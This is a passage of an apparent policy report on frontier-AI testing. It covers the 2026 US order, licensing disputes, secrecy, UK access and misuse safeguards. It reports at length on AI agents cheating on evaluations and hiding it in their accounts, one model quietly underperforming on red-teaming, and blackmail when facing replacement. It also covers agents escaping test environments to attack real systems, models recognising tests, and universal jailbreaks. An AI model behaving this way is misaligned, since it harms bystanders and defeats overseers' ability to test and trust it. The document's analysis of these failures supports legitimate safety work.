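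Open models are exempt, which is an odd gap in a policy meant to protect the public, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. The exemption may matter little at first, but within about a year a developer could release, without any review, an open model with the same abilities that led the government to review a closed one.

Intelligence agencies can use a model they test to find flaws in American software and get them repaired, even if they can do very little in 30 days to make the model itself safer, an objection raised in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on LessWrong. The order sets up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. A patched system is also better protected against a Chinese model that finds the same flaw. This part of the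 policy therefore still helps when attackers switch to a rival's untested model, whereas better safeguards on the American model would not.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supports the order on similar grounds. Companies had already begun giving trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities, and the think tank believes the order makes this a standard procedure that helps the government protect Americans and their infrastructure.

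### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies no longer have a real choice. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the law and security site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and he makes the case at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps do. Ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for the government's go-ahead before releasing the model widely. Other companies could see from these events that refusing might have consequences.

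Some on the right share Conner's worry about involuntary licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

A White House official said in July that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part in testing is voluntary. Yet The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays that statement from CNBC, also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need explicit government approval for their lists of partners who get early access to models. Both companies used to draw up those lists themselves.

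The disagreement is partly about law and partly about practice. A legal analyst writing for Just Security argues that the order could not have created a licensing system even if Trump had wanted one, because it cites no statute that would permit it and the courts would quickly block the attempt. This is compatible with Conner's point, since a company can have every legal right to refuse and still decide that refusing would be unwise. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes officials applying pressure and labs probably calculating that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

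The Anthropic case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the company was not known to have refused a test. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the directive followed a disagreement over a supposed flaw in the model's safeguards. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, and Conner accepts that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate. The episode does show that the government has a way to take a model off the market, but it is unknown whether the government would do this to a developer only for declining to be tested.

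The national-interest argument supports some pressure on companies. If developers bear only a fraction of the harm, a scheme they can ignore without penalty will produce too little testing. But nobody can hold informal pressure to a standard. Conner imagines an administration that delays one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or that gives one political party's committee early access before an election. Conner proposes a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily but require disclosure and court review, and possibly let Congress overrule the decision. The US administration may be moving towards formal duties. Its new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

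### What to keep secret

Testers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power company's network would help someone planning to do so. Developers who had seen the questions could also train a model to do well on them, which would make the test worthless. Testers who find a flaw in widely used software need to keep it secret until somebody has fixed it. According to a commentary in Semafor, a government would want to keep details of offensive hacking abilities and defences private anyway. Confidentiality may also persuade more companies to take part, since a developer will share more with testers who won't reveal its trade secrets.

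But the White House has also withheld the rules, and the case for that is much weaker. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will see the details. Semafor reports that firms outside the briefings may decline to join a scheme they know so little about. According to the LessWrong post, most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so if the thresholds are classified, even researchers at participating companies may not know whether the order covers the models they train.

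*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that critics of the framework worry, because the rules are secret, that Washington is giving favoured companies a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight done by a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already do secret work for the government and whose contracts keep them from depending on AI companies for money. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside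 assessors would add time and expense, but the proposal expects both to be manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and people.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line. The strongest arguments for secrecy concern test questions and unrepaired flaws, while the strongest for openness concern who has to take part, who decides and on what grounds. A government could publish all the rules and keep the questions classified. The public would still find it hard to judge whether testing prevents much harm, because that depends on results. Regular summaries like those UK AISI publishes would help, as CAISI's public reports did before the reported pause.

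As of mid-October 2026, the framework was still unpublished. One of the open questions Conner lists is whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to Britain.

### Britain and the dispute over first access

UK AISI mostly tests American companies' models, because those are what British people and firms use. The usual description of the policy, that a country tests its own models, therefore doesn't fit Britain well. Britain's use of foreign models also means that nearly all of its expected harm is *s*, the harm from other countries' models, which cancelled out of the payoff calculation. Britain's tests can reduce *s* if foreign developers cooperate.

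The decision to test is easy for Britain in one respect, because it has little lead of its own to lose. A late American release may inconvenience British customers for a few weeks but would otherwise do Britain almost no harm, so even modest safety benefits would justify the tests. However, Britain has to rely on access that others can withdraw.

UK AISI lost some of that access in September 2026. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the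 National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and told Politico that it was reviewing them first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now and that it was working with the government to widen access. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

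The request was consistent with the June order, which offers the US government access before any other trusted partner. On October 11, however, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times, carrying Reuters' account, reported that neither company nor a representative of Trump had responded to requests for comment.

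The dispute shows a limit to the claim that testing serves a country whatever others do. When Britain finds a flaw in a model, the United States loses nothing, and American users benefit if the developer fixes it. But only one country can be the first to hold a powerful hacking model, and that country can find weaknesses in everyone else's systems before they can. An American official who thinks mainly about that advantage has reason to keep even a close ally waiting.

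The delay is also a disadvantage for Americans. UK AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world, has experienced testers who can catch problems the American team missed. If they see a model only after the American review ends, either the release is delayed further or they have less time to test. Both institutes could test at the same time instead, but the United States would have to give up its head start on patching.

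## Accidents: what tests of model behaviour catch and miss

If an American AI agent wipes a hospital's records in Ohio, the hospital suffers the same harm whether or not Chinese companies test their models. People who want to misuse AI can switch to a rival's untested model, but no one switches models to cause an accident, so accidents are the strongest part of the case for testing regardless of what rivals do.

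The payoff condition counts only harm at home. American developers sell their models all over the world, but sales may be a poor guide to who gets hurt. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used public data to trace reported activity by OpenAI agents between March and September 2026. The agents seem to have been looking for health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. Their targets included the Australian government, and they also probed the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. These organisations were exposed because they had data online, whether or not they were OpenAI customers. Accidents involving a country's models therefore put both its own public bodies and those of its allies at risk.

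### How testers measure behaviour

Tests of behaviour measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave, while tests of ability measure what it can do. In a behaviour test, testers give an AI agent a task in a simulated setting, such as a made-up company with its own email and files, and limit what it may access or change. They run the task many times and count the runs in which the agent cheats, exceeds its permissions or resists being shut down.

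UK AISI counts cheating in its hacking tests, where an agent must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. The rules allow that break-in, but the agent cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules forbid, such as attacking the software that runs the test. A second AI model reads the record of each run and labels any cheating it finds. Staff checked this monitor against cheats they had found by hand, but it can still miss some, so the counts are minimums.

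Every model examined in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so UK AISI suggests that developers' training methods matter as well as a model's ability. This strengthens the case for testing, because developers can change how they train their models.

Testers need to watch what a model does because its own account of its behaviour can be unreliable. When UK AISI's testers asked models about their cheating, the answers often didn't disclose it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. US government testers have also found cheating in their own agent tests, and NIST warns that its review may have missed cases.

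The best-known example of resistance to shutdown also shows how a test can lead to a repair. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that was about to replace it. The model attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and in one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It now considers the fault fully removed from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But Anthropic researchers cite progress only on the original blackmail tests, and their later case studies include agents that altered records and hid a change to code.

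AI agents differ greatly, depending on the model, in how often they cheat on ordinary work tasks. The security firm Gray Swan began publishing these rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each one's rate over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

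| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
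| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's range of uncertainty is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may or may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon. The large gaps are hard to dismiss. One Google DeepMind model is at 8.0 per cent and another is at 62.8, so a government can't test one of a developer's models and then trust the rest. Gray Swan tests models after release, so the developers of the worst performers either missed the cheating or knew about it and released the models anyway. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

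### Tests that reached real systems

In one UK AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, though other tests in 2026 had worse outcomes.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated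 the incident independently. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the investigators, includes the remark that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six were hacking exercises in which the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

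- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model's written reasoning recognised at some point that the company was real, and the model carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
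- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without prompting once it had evidence that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests built by one outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

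On July 28 UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, Cyber Daily reported. Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't explicitly told them what they mustn't do there, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

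More cases came to light in October. Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on some public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged these actions less severe than earlier incidents and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The same month, agents in another firm's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

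There is much less public evidence about Chinese models. In an opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) says the American firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment. The column gives no details, so the case is weak evidence.

These incidents count both for and against testing. They showed that agents will attack strangers' systems to finish a task, a serious fault that developers can now train against. But the tests also harmed people who had no part in them. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models, which were off during the tests, would have blocked all three of its July incidents. If so, the testing conditions caused some of the harm, and any estimate of the harm that testing prevents has to subtract it.

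Ward, a critic of the practice, objects in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) that at every step a person could switch off whatever was meant to stop the model. This is a good argument against careless testing, but testers can measure the same behaviour without touching real systems. When UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, other AI models simulated the entire setting, so no action could reach the outside world. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2 per cent of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Where testers need real software and networks, they can add an automatic block. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*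 describes one that stops an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

People disagree about what to call these events. Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. Anthropic describes its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The harm to the companies whose systems the models entered is the same either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy. Retraining won't fix a badly isolated test, and a model that keeps attacking after it has recognised a real target needs more than better isolation.

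### What a test before release can't see

A release test protects the public only after release, by which time the developer may have been using the model for months. The research model in Anthropic's third incident was never meant for general release, so a policy that covered only releases would have missed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now has a separate section on internal deployment. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on internal safety research such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. If a developer uses such a model to help test the next one, the result could be falsely reassuring. A policy meant to address internal accidents would require testing before the developer starts relying on a model.

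Release tests can also miss rare faults, because no test can match the number of runs that follow a release. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A test with 125 runs would have roughly one chance in 190 of catching a fault that rare, but the same fault would turn up about 40 times a day in a model that handled a million such tasks daily. Hacking exercises aren't typical of ordinary work, where the rate could be much lower or higher.

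Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 17.1 per cent of them as significant, meaning hard to recover from, and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common such faults are. It is more useful as a source of behaviours to test for, such as destructive actions, which 622 of the reports describe.

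Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone might therefore be a poor predictor of cheating in a team.

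This finding could also make the rival relevant to a part of the argument that seemed not to involve it. If cheating spreads between models from different developers, an untested Chinese agent could make a tested American agent working alongside it less reliable. American tests would then give less protection to American companies that use the two together.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, measured it in 2026 using a version of a test Anthropic designed. The test puts a model in fictional scenarios that threaten its goals or its continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a model's score is how often it recognised the test and adjusted its responses.

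| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

DeepSeek's low score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fictional scenario, and Neo Research attributed the score to weaker reasoning ability. If awareness grows with ability, tests of behaviour will be least reliable for the most capable models, which are the main targets of a national testing policy. A high score means that good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves badly in real use.

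Bengio and colleagues warned in February that models were recognising tests more often, and a small experiment from November 2026 shows how much this can change their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares cheating on one task with and without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs with the line and 34 per cent without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes the work, which took only a couple of days, as very tentative. The result still raises a question about Gray Swan's figure of 4.1 per cent for the same model, because Fable 5.2 might cheat more often in ordinary work if it recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

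Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for part of a test, which is how they did damage in Anthropic's July incidents. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Training a model to behave the same way in tests and in the real world would help with both problems. Making tests more realistic may help with only one, because a model that has seen many realistic simulations has more reason to mistake the real world for another simulation.

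### Whether a false pass is worse than no test

A developer learns what to fix when a model fails a test, but if a faulty model passes, the fault remains, and customers may give the model more freedom or officials may stop looking for faults because of the result. On this view, a country could be safer without any test, because people would stay wary.

Whether that is right depends on how much extra trust a pass creates. Suppose that tests remove a share *e* of the harm, and that people then rely on the model more, which multiplies the remaining harm by some factor. Leaving aside what the tests cost, the country ends up worse off than with no test if that factor is greater than

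1 / (1 − e)

If tests remove 30 per cent of the harm, extra trust that increased the remaining harm by 43 per cent would cancel the benefit. If they remove half, the remaining harm would have to double, and if they remove 90 per cent, it would have to grow tenfold. The objection is therefore strongest against a weak test that officials present as proof of safety. It is much weaker if people would have trusted the model anyway, and the companies now handing work to AI agents don't seem to be waiting for government approval.

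Supporters of testing can also reply that a release test needn't be the last check. Developers can monitor a model in use, test it again after each change and withdraw it if something goes wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers some support for this. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

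That conclusion holds only where somebody monitors the models and acts on the results. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April incident for about three months before it looked at them. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known for many months that agents had taken over a German-language wiki before it told anyone. Monitors were already running when GPT-6 Astra did poor work, and they mostly missed it. UK AISI also warns that its methods for detecting cheating may become less effective as models grow more capable.

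Even so, if a model wrongly passes a test but stays on its developer's servers, monitoring should help the developer discover the mistake sooner. This mostly doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor other people's copies.

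## Misuse: tested safeguards at home and untested models from abroad

Attackers can switch from a tested domestic model to an untested foreign one, so the claim that testing serves a country's interest whatever its rivals do is harder to defend for misuse than for accidents. Testing can still make the domestic model less useful to attackers by showing its developer which safeguards to repair and when to restrict access.

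### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. So a skilled and patient attacker can probably still misuse a model that government testers have examined.

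Testing can raise the skill and patience an attacker needs. UK AISI's experts attacked the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first took them 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The fortyfold rise comes from two models in one of the areas that companies defend best, so it is weak evidence about safeguards in general. UK AISI found that some equally recent models can be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Requests outside biology often get through much more easily, and some models answered certain malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. More capable models aren't reliably safer. Scores on a standard ability test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how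 well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences.

This helps the case for testing, because a government can press a company to make more effort. It also means that an attacker refused by one American model may find another with weak safeguards before having to look abroad. A rule that covered every American developer would deal with that, but a voluntary scheme won't if the developers with the weakest safeguards stay out.

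UK AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. Its red team found a universal jailbreak that made the model produce prohibited hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Outsiders still don't know how much harm the update prevents.

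### What the institutes found in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public record of repairs. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

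From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the products, tightened enforcement of its rules and retrained some of its filters. The changes included closing gaps that could let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice an attacker and ban the account. A determined group could easily spend seven hours on an attack, but that many hours of suspicious requests on a company's own servers would give the company plenty of chances to step in. The testers also had advantages that an outsider lacks, including inside information about the safeguards and an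 exemption from OpenAI's bans.

Anthropic made concrete security improvements too after the two institutes tested its systems, NIST reported that September.

These are good results for a modest effort, but nobody knows how much harm they prevented, because attackers might not have found the same flaws. They also came only partly from testing before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the version that was already public. UK AISI's work continued through the launches of both products and wasn't tied to either. OpenAI concludes that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before launch. Testing after release suits a government worried about delay, because it doesn't hold up the launch. It is less reassuring for open-weight models, because a flaw found after release can't be removed.

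### How much harm is at stake

Safeguards prevent harm only if the model could otherwise have helped someone cause it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous content switched off.

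| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If models without filters gave beginners no clear advantage over a search engine, the filters on those models were preventing little harm from beginners in the summer of 2025. Many people had expected a clear advantage because the models scored high on biology benchmarks, and advocates of testing should take the result seriously.

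The trial doesn't settle the question for later models, or even fully for the models it tested. Only nine people finished the core tasks. The result is compatible with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, and a trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI help also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

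The models' mistakes were part of what held that group back. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact biological detail, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more accurate model would remove some of that difficulty, and developers have released several generations of models since August 2025. People's skill at using them may also have changed.

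UK AISI has found evidence to the contrary. In its study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which may explain most of the difference from the laboratory trial. But UK AISI also reports internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more did better. It has published few details of these studies, so outsiders can't weigh them against the trial. NIST is still working out how to do such studies and is taking comments on draft guidance until February 22, 2027.

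The trial also tested only beginners, so its results don't apply to someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one step. Expected harm depends on the size of the disaster as well as the chance of success, so a model that slightly raised a tiny probability could still matter a great deal.

The evidence on hacking is firmer, because testers can let a model attempt something close to the real crime. One of UK AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July 2026, reports that the best American models, with their outer layer of safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average. The two most reliable finished the whole attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. The simulated company has no security staff fighting back and no penalty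 for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into, but many real companies aren't well defended.

### How good the substitute is

An attacker who turns to a Chinese open-weight model can run it on rented computers, where no developer can monitor its use. The less capable that model is, the more protection an American model's refusal gives.

CAISI has measured this for several Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July.

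| Model | Ability compared with American models | What CAISI found about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar overall to GPT-5, about 8 months older | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older; similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw |
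| Kimi K3 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models | Did not stop it attempting attacks |

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI, which included tests that aren't public, put it eight months behind. A developer's figures for its own model are a poor guide to how soon attackers will have a good substitute for those models, which is one practical reason for a government to do its own tests.

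GLM-5.2 has better safeguards than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers to dangerous questions less detailed, and it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though still many more than the American models. But users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its safeguards. UK AISI removed none when it ran hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and still found the tests "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

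That remark comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. Those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. By July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

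Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. CAISI's September 17 assessment found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues also tested the model themselves, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has its own reasons to stress the danger of releasing weights.

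Other testers reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In an evaluation published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as the model before it, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

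The objection is strong because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which led UK AISI and CAISI to conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gets it into the network. A refusal from an American model is therefore already a minor inconvenience to a criminal targeting such companies, who can use Kimi K3 instead.

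### Whether it matters that the foreign model is untested

Removable safeguards may be a bigger problem with the Chinese model than a lack of testing, although people who make this objection usually describe it as untested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test it and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But anyone who downloads the weights can undo much of whatever protection those two weeks added.

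If China required thorough tests of every model but still let developers publish the weights, an attacker would lose very little. A Chinese model is a good substitute because it is capable and anyone can have a copy. In the payoff argument, American testing could prevent less harm when the rival doesn't test. If the rival's models are open-weight, American testing may prevent less misuse whether or not the rival tests.

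This makes the phrase "whatever a rival does" more accurate, because whether China tests has less effect on what American testing achieves. But it also makes American testing less valuable against misuse, and a promise from Beijing to test wouldn't restore that value. It would help much more if Chinese developers kept their most dangerous models closed.

Tests could still help if they changed what a developer released. A developer might keep the weights private after a bad result, or leave harmful material out of the training data. UK AISI reports early evidence that leaving out such material can work without damaging useful abilities, but it isn't clear how precise or effective this is in practice.

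### What testing at home still prevents

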